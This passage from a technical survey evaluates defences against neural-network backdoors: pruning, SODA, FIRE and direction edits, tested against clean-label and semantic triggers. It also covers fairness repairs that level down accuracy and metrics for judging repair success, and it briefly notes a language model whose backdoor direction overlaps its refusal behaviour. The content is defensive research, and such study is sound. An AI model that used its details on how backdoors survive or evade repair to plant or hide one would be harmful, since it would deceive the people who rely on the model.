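To repair the triggered 7, the defender has to remove more than 2 of the neuron's 3 points, which means scaling its output to below a third. To keep the clean 4 correctly classified, they have to leave more than half of the output in place, so no scaling factor does both. Fine-Pruning might never prune this neuron, because it prunes idle neurons first and this one is active on every clean 4. It could reach the accuracy limit and stop before then.

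Methods that search for new weights, such as CARE, have more options. If the trigger's signal reaches the neuron through an input that is zero on clean 4s, setting that input's weight to zero removes the trigger's 3 points and keeps the 2 points from the shape of a 4. But if the trigger and the shape of a 4 arrive through the same inputs, no change to this neuron's weights will fully separate them, and the defender has to look in an earlier layer.

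### Clean-label backdoors in spiking networks

One might expect clean-label poisoning to produce shared neurons, because the trigger appears only on genuine examples of the target class, alongside the features the network uses to recognise that class. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning against such backdoors in spiking neural networks. A neuron in these networks adds up its input over time and emits a pulse, or spike, when the total crosses a threshold. The inputs are recordings from event cameras, which register when each pixel becomes brighter or darker. The trigger changes only the timing of these events, for instance by squeezing the whole recording into a short burst, and leaves the number of events at each pixel the same.

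The tests covered three datasets (digits, hand gestures and everyday objects) and two architectures (a convolutional network and a small transformer), with three training runs for each combination. The best version of the trigger for each combination reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in five of the six combinations and 84% in the other.

For the pruning test, Riaño and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last spiking layer before the output by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings. They switched off the least active neurons first, about 1% of the layer at a time, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The table gives the changes in percentage points and, where ASR changed, the standard error over the three runs.

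| Dataset | Network | Fall in clean accuracy | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Convolutional | 4 | 0 |
| Digits | Transformer | 4 | 0 |
| Gestures | Convolutional | 5 | 25 ± 14 |
| Gestures | Transformer | 5 | 0 |
| Objects | Convolutional | 4 | 12 ± 11 |
| Objects | Transformer | 4 | 28 ± 27 |

ASR was unchanged in three combinations and fell by at most 28 points in the others. Riaño and colleagues attribute the two largest falls to variation between runs. That is a fair judgment of pruning's reliability, but the average fall of 28 points had a standard error of 27, which is about what three runs would give if ASR hardly changed in two and fell by some 80 points in the third. Pruning may therefore have removed most of the backdoor in one network.

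Their explanation is that a clean-label poison never changes the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean recordings already use. This fits the results, but they did not measure which neurons respond to the trigger. The same argument would also apply to mislabelled training images, which don't change the weights directly either, and the study has no pruning test with false labels. *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), an earlier study by the same four researchers, did use relabelled recordings in spiking networks, and pruning again substantially reduced clean accuracy on most datasets. With larger triggers, pruning tended to reduce clean accuracy more and ASR less. So the difficulty may come from spiking networks or from strong triggers as much as from clean labels.

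The training schedule may also have contributed to this sharing. Each network trained first on clean recordings and on poisoned ones only in a second phase, when it already used its neurons for normal recognition.

The results may not carry over to ordinary image classifiers. Wu and Wang tested their pruning method, ANP, against six attacks, two of them clean-label. ASR after pruning averaged 1.2%, so it was at most about 7% for any one attack. ANP prunes sensitive neurons instead of idle ones, which may be the better criterion when the backdoor's neurons are also active on clean images.

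Riaño and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning in Fine-Pruning. They expect it would have restored accuracy without removing the backdoor. That is plausible, but in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, fine-tuning after pruning removed one backdoor almost completely and revived another.

### Semantic backdoors

In a semantic backdoor, such as one that makes a network classify green cars as frogs, the trigger is already in the images, so the attacker only has to change labels. Sun and colleagues, who presented their SODA method at USENIX Security 2024, suggest that neurons for "green" and "wheels" together contribute to the class "frog". Neither is a backdoor neuron in the usual sense, since switching off "green" could make the network worse at recognizing real frogs, and switching off "wheels" could make it worse at recognizing ordinary cars and trucks.

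SODA first identifies the two classes involved in the backdoor. For each class, it correlates the causal scores of the neurons in the last dense layer with their average scores for the other classes. One classifier of digits on coloured backgrounds assigned 8s on blue backgrounds to class 3. The correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine classes, so SODA flagged class 3 as the target.

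SODA finds the source class by looking for clean images that already get an unusually high score for the target. Here the 8s had the highest average, 1.67, with the 5s next at 1.08. This step relies on some ordinary resemblance between the source and target classes, such as the similar shapes of 8 and 3.

The defender has no images with the trigger, so SODA makes substitutes. It starts from a clean image of the source class and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to maximise

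f_t(i) − λ·‖i‖²,

where f_t(i) is the score of image i for the target class t and the second term discourages extreme pixel values. It stops when the network assigns the image to the target with high enough probability, or after a fixed number of steps. SODA makes up to 100 such images, gives them their original label, and trains on the loss

L = ℓ(clean and reconstructed images, correct labels) − α·ℓ(reconstructed images, target label).

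The second term rewards a low target-class probability on the reconstructed images. The repair may change only weights on paths through the neurons with outlying causal scores. A shared neuron can therefore keep its ordinary function while contributing less to the backdoor, which pruning doesn't allow.

In 14 backdoored networks trained on six datasets, SODA reduced ASR from an average of 97.2% to 0%. Clean accuracy fell by 2 points on average and by 4.9 at worst. The defender needed clean images equal to 5% of the training set, and each repair took at most about four minutes. SODA also correctly identified seven networks without a backdoor as clean. Neural Cleanse missed all 14 backdoors and flagged three of the clean networks. It searches for an unusually small trigger, so it is poorly suited to backdoors triggered by a property like the colour of a car.

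The ASRs of zero are less certain than they look, because semantic triggers are rare by design and few test images contain them. Every change in ASR that the paper reports for other methods on the two green-car networks is zero or a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the test set contained only seven green cars. Zero successes out of seven is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 35%. The result for the 8s on blue backgrounds is more certain, because the figures suggest about 59 test images. Sun and colleagues also don't report recovered accuracy, so a repaired network might still misclassify green cars, for example as trucks.

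Their tests of ANP show that pruning can sometimes remove semantic backdoors. On two traffic-sign networks, ANP eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 5 points in one and 1 point in the other. In a sign-language classifier, it removed nearly all of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 19 points, as one would expect if the backdoor and normal recognition shared neurons. In five other networks, ASR did not change and accuracy hardly changed, so ANP had probably pruned very little. These failures therefore don't show whether the neurons were shared.

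### Separating the functions by layer or direction

A backdoor and normal recognition may be separable even if every neuron in a layer serves both. Suppose normal recognition depends on the sum of two activations, h1 + h2, and the backdoor on their difference, h1 − h2. A clean image gives (2, 2), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 0. The trigger adds (1.5, −1.5), which gives (3.5, 0.5), so the sum is still 4 but the difference is now 3. Pruning either neuron changes the sum, but subtracting (1.5, −1.5) from the triggered image's activations restores (2, 2).

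Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They took 100 clean images, added the known trigger to each, and averaged the resulting change in all of a layer's activations:

b = average of [h(triggered image) − h(clean image)].

The vector b is the trigger-activated change (TAC) for the whole layer. The method, FIRE, subtracts b from the activations of a triggered image and runs the later layers as usual, instead of pruning the neurons with the largest entries in b.

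They tried this at five depths in 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. At the best depth, recovered accuracy was within one point of clean accuracy in ten of the 21, although the paper says over half. The largest gap was 13.4 points. This is good evidence that one direction often captures most of the trigger's effect.

The right depth depended on the attack. The table shows recovered accuracy for three attacks on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was between 91% and 94%. In the input-aware attack, the trigger varies from image to image.

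| Attack | After first convolution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Input-aware | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

For the Blended attack, the last block was the worst place to intervene, yet CARE and SODA look for neurons only in dense layers near the output. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that the best place is the earliest point where the trigger causes a stable shift, before later layers discard the image's real content.

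However, FIRE leaves the network's weights unchanged instead of repairing them, and subtracts b only from images that a separate detector has flagged as triggered. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant to clean images. When the trigger is unknown, FIRE estimates the direction from flagged images as they arrive, and recovered accuracy after ten of them ranged from 42% to 89%. The seven attacks also include no clean-label or semantic backdoors, where shared neurons are the main worry.

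A permanent edit would remove the direction from the weights. If d is the direction scaled to length 1, replacing a layer's weights W by

W − d·(dᵀW)

means that the weighted inputs can no longer produce any output along d. The edit can alter every neuron in the layer, but only in this one respect. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) used a trigger direction both to intervene on activations and to edit weights, and reports lower ASRs. Its authors do not offer this as a defence, because finding the direction required full knowledge of the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) adds that such a direction is specific to one model and one trigger, so a defender cannot reuse one from another network.

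Backdoors can share directions with normal behavior, just as they can share neurons. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that removing a language model's backdoor direction also weakened its refusal of harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with the refusal directions. The method therefore had to protect the refusal directions explicitly. An image classifier would need similar protection for all its classes.

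*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the difficult cases in image classifiers. The defence averages each class's activations in a late layer and takes the direction from each class's average to that of the target class. It then fine-tunes the whole network on clean images while penalising movement in that direction. It requires the target class, which is inferred with Neural Cleanse, but not the trigger.

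The table shows ASR/clean accuracy for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and three semantic triggers in a celebrity face classifier. FT-SAM, the comparison method, also fine-tunes the network but uses no direction.

| Trigger | Before repair | FT-SAM | Direction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label signal | 89.0% / 92.9% | 37.5% / 93.2% | 0.3% / 87.2% |
| Sunglasses | 86.2% / 93.3% | 26.0% / 89.4% | 5.0% / 71.7% |
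| Tattoo | 72.1% / 78.4% | 9.2% / 92.3% | 2.4% / 86.5% |
| Mask | 99.7% / 69.2% | 48.2% / 75.9% | 3.3% / 63.5% |

In all four cases, the direction penalty removed more of the backdoor than FT-SAM but left lower clean accuracy. With sunglasses, accuracy fell by almost 22 points. This loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because the direction towards the target class also helps the network recognise genuine images of that class.

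## What a fairness repair can leave or make worse

When the direction penalty damaged a face classifier, its clean accuracy fell. Damage from a fairness repair can be harder to notice, because the fault is a gap between groups, which also shrinks when the better-served group gets worse results.

### Closing a gap by serving everyone worse

Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the people in one group and 85% in another, and a repair brings both groups to 84%. The gap falls from ten points to zero, but errors rise from 5 to 16 per 100 people in the first group and from 15 to 16 in the second. Philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down when equality comes from making the better-off worse off, and this repair makes the worse-off group worse off too.

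With groups of equal size, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, so the repair would fail CARE's three-point limit. A repair that lowers accuracies of 90% and 86% to 85.5% each would pass, because overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points. It closes the gap but leaves both groups worse off.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, looked for this in seven fairness methods for image classifiers. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", and compared accuracy for men and women with and without each method, using the same kind of network. On average over 13 labels, all seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. Four of the losses were below 0.6 points and may be little more than noise, but the largest was 5.1 points.

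The table shows three of the methods. The true positive rate is the share of people with an attribute whom the classifier labels as having it, and many fairness methods aim to equalise this rate.

| Training | Accuracy, better / worse group | True positive rate, better / worse group | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% / 90.1% | 73.9% / 61.3% | 12.5 |
| With a penalty on the gap | 94.4% / 87.9% | 56.1% / 52.3% | 3.8 |
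| Ordinary (smaller network) | 93.9% / 91.4% | 80.9% / 72.9% | 8.0 |
| FairMixup | 90.4% / 86.4% | 47.9% / 44.3% | 3.6 |
| Ordinary (one network for all labels) | 93.7% / 89.5% | 72.3% / 57.1% | 15.2 |
| Domain-independent | 93.0% / 88.9% | 75.6% / 66.1% | 9.6 |

FairMixup more than halved the gap, but the classifier then missed over half of the positive cases in both groups. The penalty also widened the gap in accuracy from 4.3 to 6.6 points, even though it narrowed the gap in true positive rates. Domain-independent training is a partial exception, since it raised the true positive rate of both groups but lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points in each.

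Zietlow and colleagues attribute the pattern to the capacity of these networks. A large network makes almost no errors on its training images, so a penalty computed on those images has almost no error gap to correct. The gap appears on new images, where it depends on how well the network generalises for each group. The penalty can still shrink this gap by levelling down, which means making the network worse, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no gap. A repair that measures the gap on held-out images has errors to work with, but it can also level down. In CARE's experiments, editing random neurons greatly reduced accuracy. This looks like levelling down, although only accuracy for each group could confirm it.

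*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to the common practice of requiring equality between groups and then choosing the most accurate model that satisfies it. The requirement doesn't specify the level at which the groups should be equal. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-served group. Their own method, which adds synthetic training images, raised that accuracy from 90.1% to 90.4% but widened the gap in true positive rates, the usual measure of unfairness, from 12.5 to 14.3 points.

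Fairness can improve without levelling down. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested several methods on recognising blond hair in CelebA, with groups defined by combinations of hair colour and gender. Accuracy in the worst group was 44.8% with ordinary training, 87.6% with GroupDRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, and 89.9% after retraining only the last layer on balanced data. GroupDRO and last-layer retraining both require a group label for each training or validation image.

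### Fair to each person but not to each group

A classifier is counterfactually fair if changing only a person's protected attribute, and whatever that attribute causes, would not change its answer. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found that image classifiers that meet this standard often still have gaps between groups.

To test it, Jung and colleagues needed pairs of photographs that differ only in the person's apparent sex. They gave an image editor instructions such as "turn the woman into a man" for 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another set of faces. They kept a pair if at least three of five annotators accepted it, which left 230 and 144 pairs, now the datasets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Five other annotators agreed that the edit had changed the apparent sex in 97% and 99% of the pairs, and that hair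 colour and smile were unchanged in 96% and 94%. The remaining pairs are not a random sample, since 80% of the edits to men in CelebA failed, compared with 57% of those to women.

The proposed explanation involves a third attribute that is correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 50% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. Changing only a person's sex never changes its answer, so it is counterfactually fair. If 80% of blond women and 20% of blond men have long hair, it still recognises 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the women but only 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% of the men.

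Their theorem limits how large such a gap can be. For a counterfactually fair classifier, groups A and B, true class y and prediction l,

|P(Y = l | A, y) − P(Y = l | B, y)| ≤ Σ P(x | y) · max |P(Y = l | x, g) − P(Y = l | x, g′)|,

where Y is the prediction, x is the visible evidence for the true class, the sum runs over all x, and g and g′ are any two appearances of the third attribute. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the actual gap is 0.24. A classifier that ignores hair length has a bound of zero and therefore no gap. The theorem doesn't show that a classifier sensitive to hair length must have one, only that it can.

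The task in the CelebA experiments was to recognise blond hair. "Paired training" penalises the network for giving different outputs for a photograph and its edited version. The group gap compares how often the classifier gives each answer for men and for women of the same true class, and takes the largest difference. For the last column, Jung and colleagues lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 photographs.

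| Training | Accuracy | Answers changed by editing sex | Group gap | Answers changed by editing hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 | 15.3% |
| Paired | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 | 20.4% |
| CKD | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 | 10.9% |

Paired training made the classifier much more consistent across edits but didn't narrow the group gap. It's uncertain whether it widened the gap, because the gap with ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over four runs. The results were similar on LFW, where editing sex changed 9.2% of answers instead of 18.1%, while the group gap was 8.7 points instead of 7.7.

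As a remedy, Jung and colleagues propose counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), which uses an ordinarily trained network as a teacher. For each pair, they average the teacher's internal representations of the two photographs and train a new network to match this average on both. The average hides the person's sex, and matching the teacher keeps the new network from relying on hair length instead. They expect an ordinary teacher to be suitable because it relies mostly on sex and therefore less on hair length. The gap on CelebA was 13.2 points with an ordinary teacher and 34.5 points with a teacher from paired training.

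CKD had the smallest group gap on both face datasets, but not by much. On CelebA, an older method that makes the two groups' internal features more alike reached a gap of 14.4 points when it also trained on the edited photographs, with slightly better accuracy and consistency than CKD. Jung and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the gap may have narrowed partly because accuracy fell for the better-served group. CKD also retrains the whole network. A localised repair that selects neurons by changing only the protected attribute, as CARE does, would miss neurons that respond to hair length.

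### When one shortcut compensates for another

Hair length is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection with it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to study classifiers trained on data with two shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 images. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

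Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. They found that many methods reduce reliance on one of these shortcuts but increase reliance on the other. Worst-group accuracy, which Zietlow and colleagues recommend, would show only the drop when both are misleading.

They also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all test images lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%, and that of the models they tested by 10.7 points on average. On images of cartons, the watermark raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points, and by 52 points for a version trained on restyled images to reduce its reliance on texture. This is weak evidence that one shortcut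 replaced another, because with 50 test images per class the difference is only six cartons, and across all classes the watermark lowered this version's accuracy less.

*MiMu* (2025) still described the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown. Alavi has since offered an explanation that does not require the network to rely more on the remaining shortcut. In a simplified linear model, each feature adds to the score for the correct class if it agrees with the label and subtracts from it if it misleads. The classifier is right when the total is positive. Suppose the car counts for 2 points, the background for 4 and the object for 3.

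| Image | Before repair | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 (right) | 2 + 3 = 5 (right) |
| Only the background misleads | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 (right) | 2 + 3 = 5 (right) |
| Only the object misleads | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 (right) | 2 − 3 = −1 (wrong) |
| Both mislead | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 (wrong) | 2 − 3 = −1 (wrong) |

The object always contributes 3 points to the score. Images with a misleading object are now misclassified because the background no longer outweighs it. The worst score in the table still improves, from −5 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut never lowers the worst group's accuracy.

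Neutralising one shortcut can lower accuracy on images where another is misleading. Alavi tested this on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8% after neutralising one shortcut, and to 98.2% after neutralising both. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, neutralising four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. On UrbanCars, JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the images the first model got wrong, closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

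These results fit the theory well, but most of the shortcuts are artificial. Alavi also says that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Groups within groups

A repair can close the gaps for two protected attributes and still leave large differences in the classifier's results for people who differ in only one of them. For example, suppose a classifier accepts or rejects passport photographs of people in four groups of 100.

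| | Young | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 40 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Men | 40 | 80 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both genders | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The gaps for gender and for age are both zero, yet the classifier accepts 80% of young women and 40% of older women. With four equally sized groups, zero gaps only ensure that groups differing in both gender and age have equal acceptance rates. They don't limit how far apart the rates of the two pairs can be.

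A repair method may have no way to represent unfairness between finer groups. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) defines its neuron repair for a single protected attribute with two values. Finer groups can greatly change the result. In one test by Zietlow and colleagues, ordinary training gave 85.7% accuracy for the worse-served gender, but 62.2% for the worst group when people were grouped by both gender and true label. (They chose the training checkpoint separately for each figure.) Finer groups also need more data. Five attributes with two values each make 32 groups, so a test set of 1,000 people has an average of about 31 per group. For a group that small, an acceptance rate of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

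### Did the repair move the fault, or did nobody measure it?

If someone finds the difference between young and older women only after a repair meant to close a gender gap, the repair may have created the difference, or it may have existed before the repair. This table shows both cases. Each starts with acceptance rates of 70% for women and 50% for men, and the two cases have the same rates after the repair.

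| Group | Before, if the repair moved the fault | Before, if nobody had measured it | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Older women | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Young men | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Older men | 50% | 70% | 80% |

In the first history, the repair created the 40-point difference among women. In the second, it lowered every woman's chances by ten points and raised every man's by ten, leaving the difference among women unchanged. The person doing the repair can tell which happened by running the unrepaired network on the same images and comparing all four groups. They always have that network, so the check takes little effort.

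Comparing accuracy across groups is not enough to measure reliance on a shortcut, because a group's accuracy can fall even if the network relies on the misleading feature no more than before. Measuring reliance requires pairs of images that differ only in that feature. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes such pairs from UrbanCars by replacing only the background or removing only the object. Running the network on these pairs before and after the repair would show how much each shortcut affects the score in each case. If the object's effect grows, the network has shifted its reliance to the object. If the effect was already large and stays the same, the earlier test missed it.

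The comparison has to use scores, not just final answers. In the car example, swapping a matching object for a misleading one lowers the score by 6 points both before and after the repair. Before the repair, the score falls from 9 to 3 and the answer stays the same, while afterwards it falls from 5 to −1 and the answer changes. Counting changed answers would wrongly suggest that the network had come to rely more on the object. Jung and colleagues counted changed answers, so their hair-length results have the same ambiguity. A repair can also rescale all the scores, so the object's effect should be compared with the effect of swapping the car itself.

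A localised edit can also be checked by restoring the original weights a few neurons at a time. If restoring a neuron's weights shrinks the new disparity, the edit to that neuron contributed to it. Repeating the experiment with equally large edits to random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons mattered. With faces, the difficult part is making the matched pairs, since annotators rejected about two thirds of the edited CelebA photographs.

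## How the success of a repair is measured

Most published results for backdoor repair consist of two numbers, the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. Both are averages over many images, so they can stay almost the same even when a repair seriously damages part of what the network could do.

### What an unchanged average can hide

Suppose a classifier classifies 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly. A repair makes it misclassify 450 of those images and corrects its answers on 400 of the 800 it had wrong.

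| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 8,750 | 450 | 9,200 |
| Wrong before | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 9,150 | 850 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 92.0% to 91.5%, although the network now misclassifies 4.9% of the images it used to classify correctly. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between correct answers lost and gained, so on 10,000 test images the same half-point fall could come from as few as 50 losses or as many as 850.

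Losses can also be concentrated in a single class, such as stop signs in a traffic-sign classifier. Suppose the class has 1,000 images, and the classifier got 920 of them right before the repair. If 300 of the 450 losses are in that class, and the repair corrects none of the class's existing errors, its accuracy falls from 92% to 62%.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, distinguish the two things that clean accuracy tends to run together. "Aggregate clean utility" is how well the repaired network does on ordinary images overall. "Benign-performance preservation" is how much of its earlier performance on each class survives. If A_c is the accuracy on class c, the change and the loss for that class are

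R_c = A_c(after) − A_c(before)

D_c = max(−R_c, 0),

so a class that improves has a loss of zero. The change in overall accuracy is the sum of w_c·R_c over all classes, where w_c is the class's share of the test images. A loss in one class can vanish from this sum in two ways. With 100 classes of equal size, a 30-point loss in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a 30-point gain in another class would cancel even that.

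Song and colleagues summarise the losses with two numbers. The worst-class loss, D_max, is the largest D_c. The tail loss is

D_tail = min over η of [ η + Σ max(D_c − η, 0) / ((1 − α)·C) ],

where C is the number of classes and α is 0.8. This is simply the average loss in the worst-hit fifth of the classes, and the formula is there to handle cases where a fifth isn't a whole number. Take two repairs of a ten-class network, one with losses of 30, 0, 0 and so on, the other with losses of 30, 28, 26, 24 and then zeros. Both have a worst-class loss of 30, but the tail loss is 15 for the first and 29 for the second.

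### What six repairs did to individual classes

Song and colleagues applied these measures to fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP, NAD, I-BAU and D3, a newer method that pushes the network's weights away from their backdoored starting point. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign images, using networks backdoored by BadNets, WaNet and an attack whose trigger varies with the image. They ran each repair three times on the same backdoored network, with clean images equal to 5% of the training set.

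Every method produces a series of candidate networks, for instance after different amounts of pruning. From each series, Song and colleagues chose the candidate with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, and only then looked at individual classes. The chosen repairs are therefore the ones that would have looked best in an ordinary paper. The table shows some results for CIFAR-100, with changes and losses in percentage points.

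| Attack | Repair | ASR left | Change in accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| BadNets | Fine-Pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| BadNets | ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| BadNets | I-BAU | 0.8% | −4.6 | 17.3 | 29.0 |
| WaNet | ANP | 2.3% | +2.2 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| Image-dependent trigger | Fine-Pruning | 8.4% | +5.2 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
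| Image-dependent trigger | D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 11.1 | 25.0 |

The repair in the last row is close to perfect by the two usual measures, because it removes almost all of the backdoor and slightly improves overall accuracy. But in each of the three runs, at least one class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy.

Some of these losses may be due to chance rather than to a repair harming particular classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and any retraining changes some of the classifier's answers. Suppose a repair randomly makes an average of ten images in each class newly wrong and ten others newly right. The accuracy of a class would then typically change by about √20 ≈ 4.5 points. Among 100 classes, the worst-affected class would lose about 11 points, and the worst-affected fifth would lose about 6 on average. The figures for fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning on BadNets are not far above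 that, and Song and colleagues give no such baseline. However, chance cannot explain a loss of 52 points and is unlikely to explain one of 25.

The 52-point loss fell on the target class. This fits the earlier concern that the neurons able to produce the target class include those that recognise its genuine members. Across the two CIFAR datasets, the target class had the largest loss in every ANP run for five of the six combinations of dataset and attack. The pattern was much weaker for the other methods. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class did not have the largest loss in any run.

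The classes that a repair harms most vary from one repair to another, so a defender cannot simply watch a fixed set. Song and colleagues took the worst-hit fifth of classes under each repair and compared these sets by dividing the number of classes that two sets share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.22, with a range of 0.04 to 0.75. Two random sets of 20 classes out of 100 would score about 0.11, so the median overlap is above chance but small.

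The same discrepancy appeared with two other target classes, two other architectures and two clean-label attacks, though its size varied widely. ANP's tail loss against WaNet on CIFAR-100 was 2.6 points on one architecture and 15.4 on another. Against one of the clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points and accuracy on the worst class by 13.8. Each combination was tested on only one backdoored network, so the individual figures are less certain than the general pattern.

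These measures still work on whole classes. If a repair causes twelve images in a class to be misclassified and corrects twelve others, the class has a loss of zero, even if the newly misclassified images have something in common. Only an image-by-image comparison, as in the table of 10,000, would find them.

The images that a repaired network newly gets wrong might have something in common, judging by research on pruning for compression. Engineers often prune networks to make them smaller and faster, with hardly any change in overall accuracy. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* that this compression caused disproportionately many errors on a small subset of images, and that pruning did most harm where features were underrepresented in the data. Compression removes many more weights than a localised repair and chooses them differently,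 so the size of the effect may differ. But most pruning repairs use overall accuracy to decide when to stop, and rare kinds of image have little influence on it.

### A low attack success rate

Because ASR ignores errors outside the target class, a network that has stopped working will often have an excellent ASR.

Abad and colleagues report an extreme case in their survey of defences. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, I-BAU left an average ASR of between 0.1% and 4.4%, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. But clean accuracy was only between 1.0% and 2.1%, and recovered accuracy was almost certainly no better. I-BAU still ranks among the three best defences on the survey's measure of how consistent ASR is across datasets, because that measure also leaves out accuracy.

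A ruined network can also have a high ASR. After NAD, the ImageNet networks had a clean accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing, and an average ASR of 42.9% or 50.0%. ASR was 50.0% even for networks that had never had a backdoor. These averages match the simple fractions 3/7 and 1/2, which suggests that each repaired network assigned all images to a single class, and that this class was the target in about half of the runs. If so, these ASRs are unrelated to whether the backdoor survived.

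An ASR should also be compared with its value before the repair and with the rate in a clean network, where some images with a trigger are misclassified into the target class by ordinary error. In the survey's experiments, WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-100 averaged only 34% to 48% with no defence, so a defence that left 30% would have achieved little. The clean-network rate was between 0.3% and 0.8% for most defences on CIFAR-100. A repair that pushes ASR well below the clean rate may have made the network less likely to predict the target class for any image.

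### Scoring a repair with an inverted trigger

CARE's first evaluation used the same inverted trigger to repair the classifier and to measure the attack success rate (ASR), so the reported ASR could make the repair look more effective than it was.

In one network, Wang and colleagues measured average backdoor neuron activations of 8.10 with the inverted trigger and 17.11 with the real one. Suppose a repair lowers the bias of each of these neurons by 10. With ReLU, a neuron at 8.10 falls to zero, so the inverted trigger no longer has any effect through it. A neuron at 17.11 falls only to 7.11, close to the 8.10 at which the inverted trigger worked before the repair.

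Researchers can easily avoid the problem because they planted the backdoor themselves and have the real trigger. They can repair the network with the inverted trigger, as a defender would, and then test the repair with the real one. For SHARPEN, Sun and colleagues used the real trigger in both steps.

A defender has to rely on a new estimate of the trigger, made by running trigger inversion again on the repaired network, preferably from different starting points or with a different method. If the search finds another unusually small pattern for the same class, the repair has probably failed. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because inversion misses some backdoors even before any repair. Abad and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and two other detectors could detect BadNets but missed successful cases of Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023.

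### Combining two aims in one score

With ASR and accuracy pulling in different directions, it is tempting to add them up. Sun and colleagues rank repairs by

score = ΔACC − ΔASR,

where both changes are percentages of the value before the repair. The table shows two methods on VGG16 with BadNets, with the levels worked out from those changes.

| Repair | Change in ASR | Change in accuracy | ASR after | Accuracy after | Score |
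|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | −99.84% | −11.30% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 88.54 |
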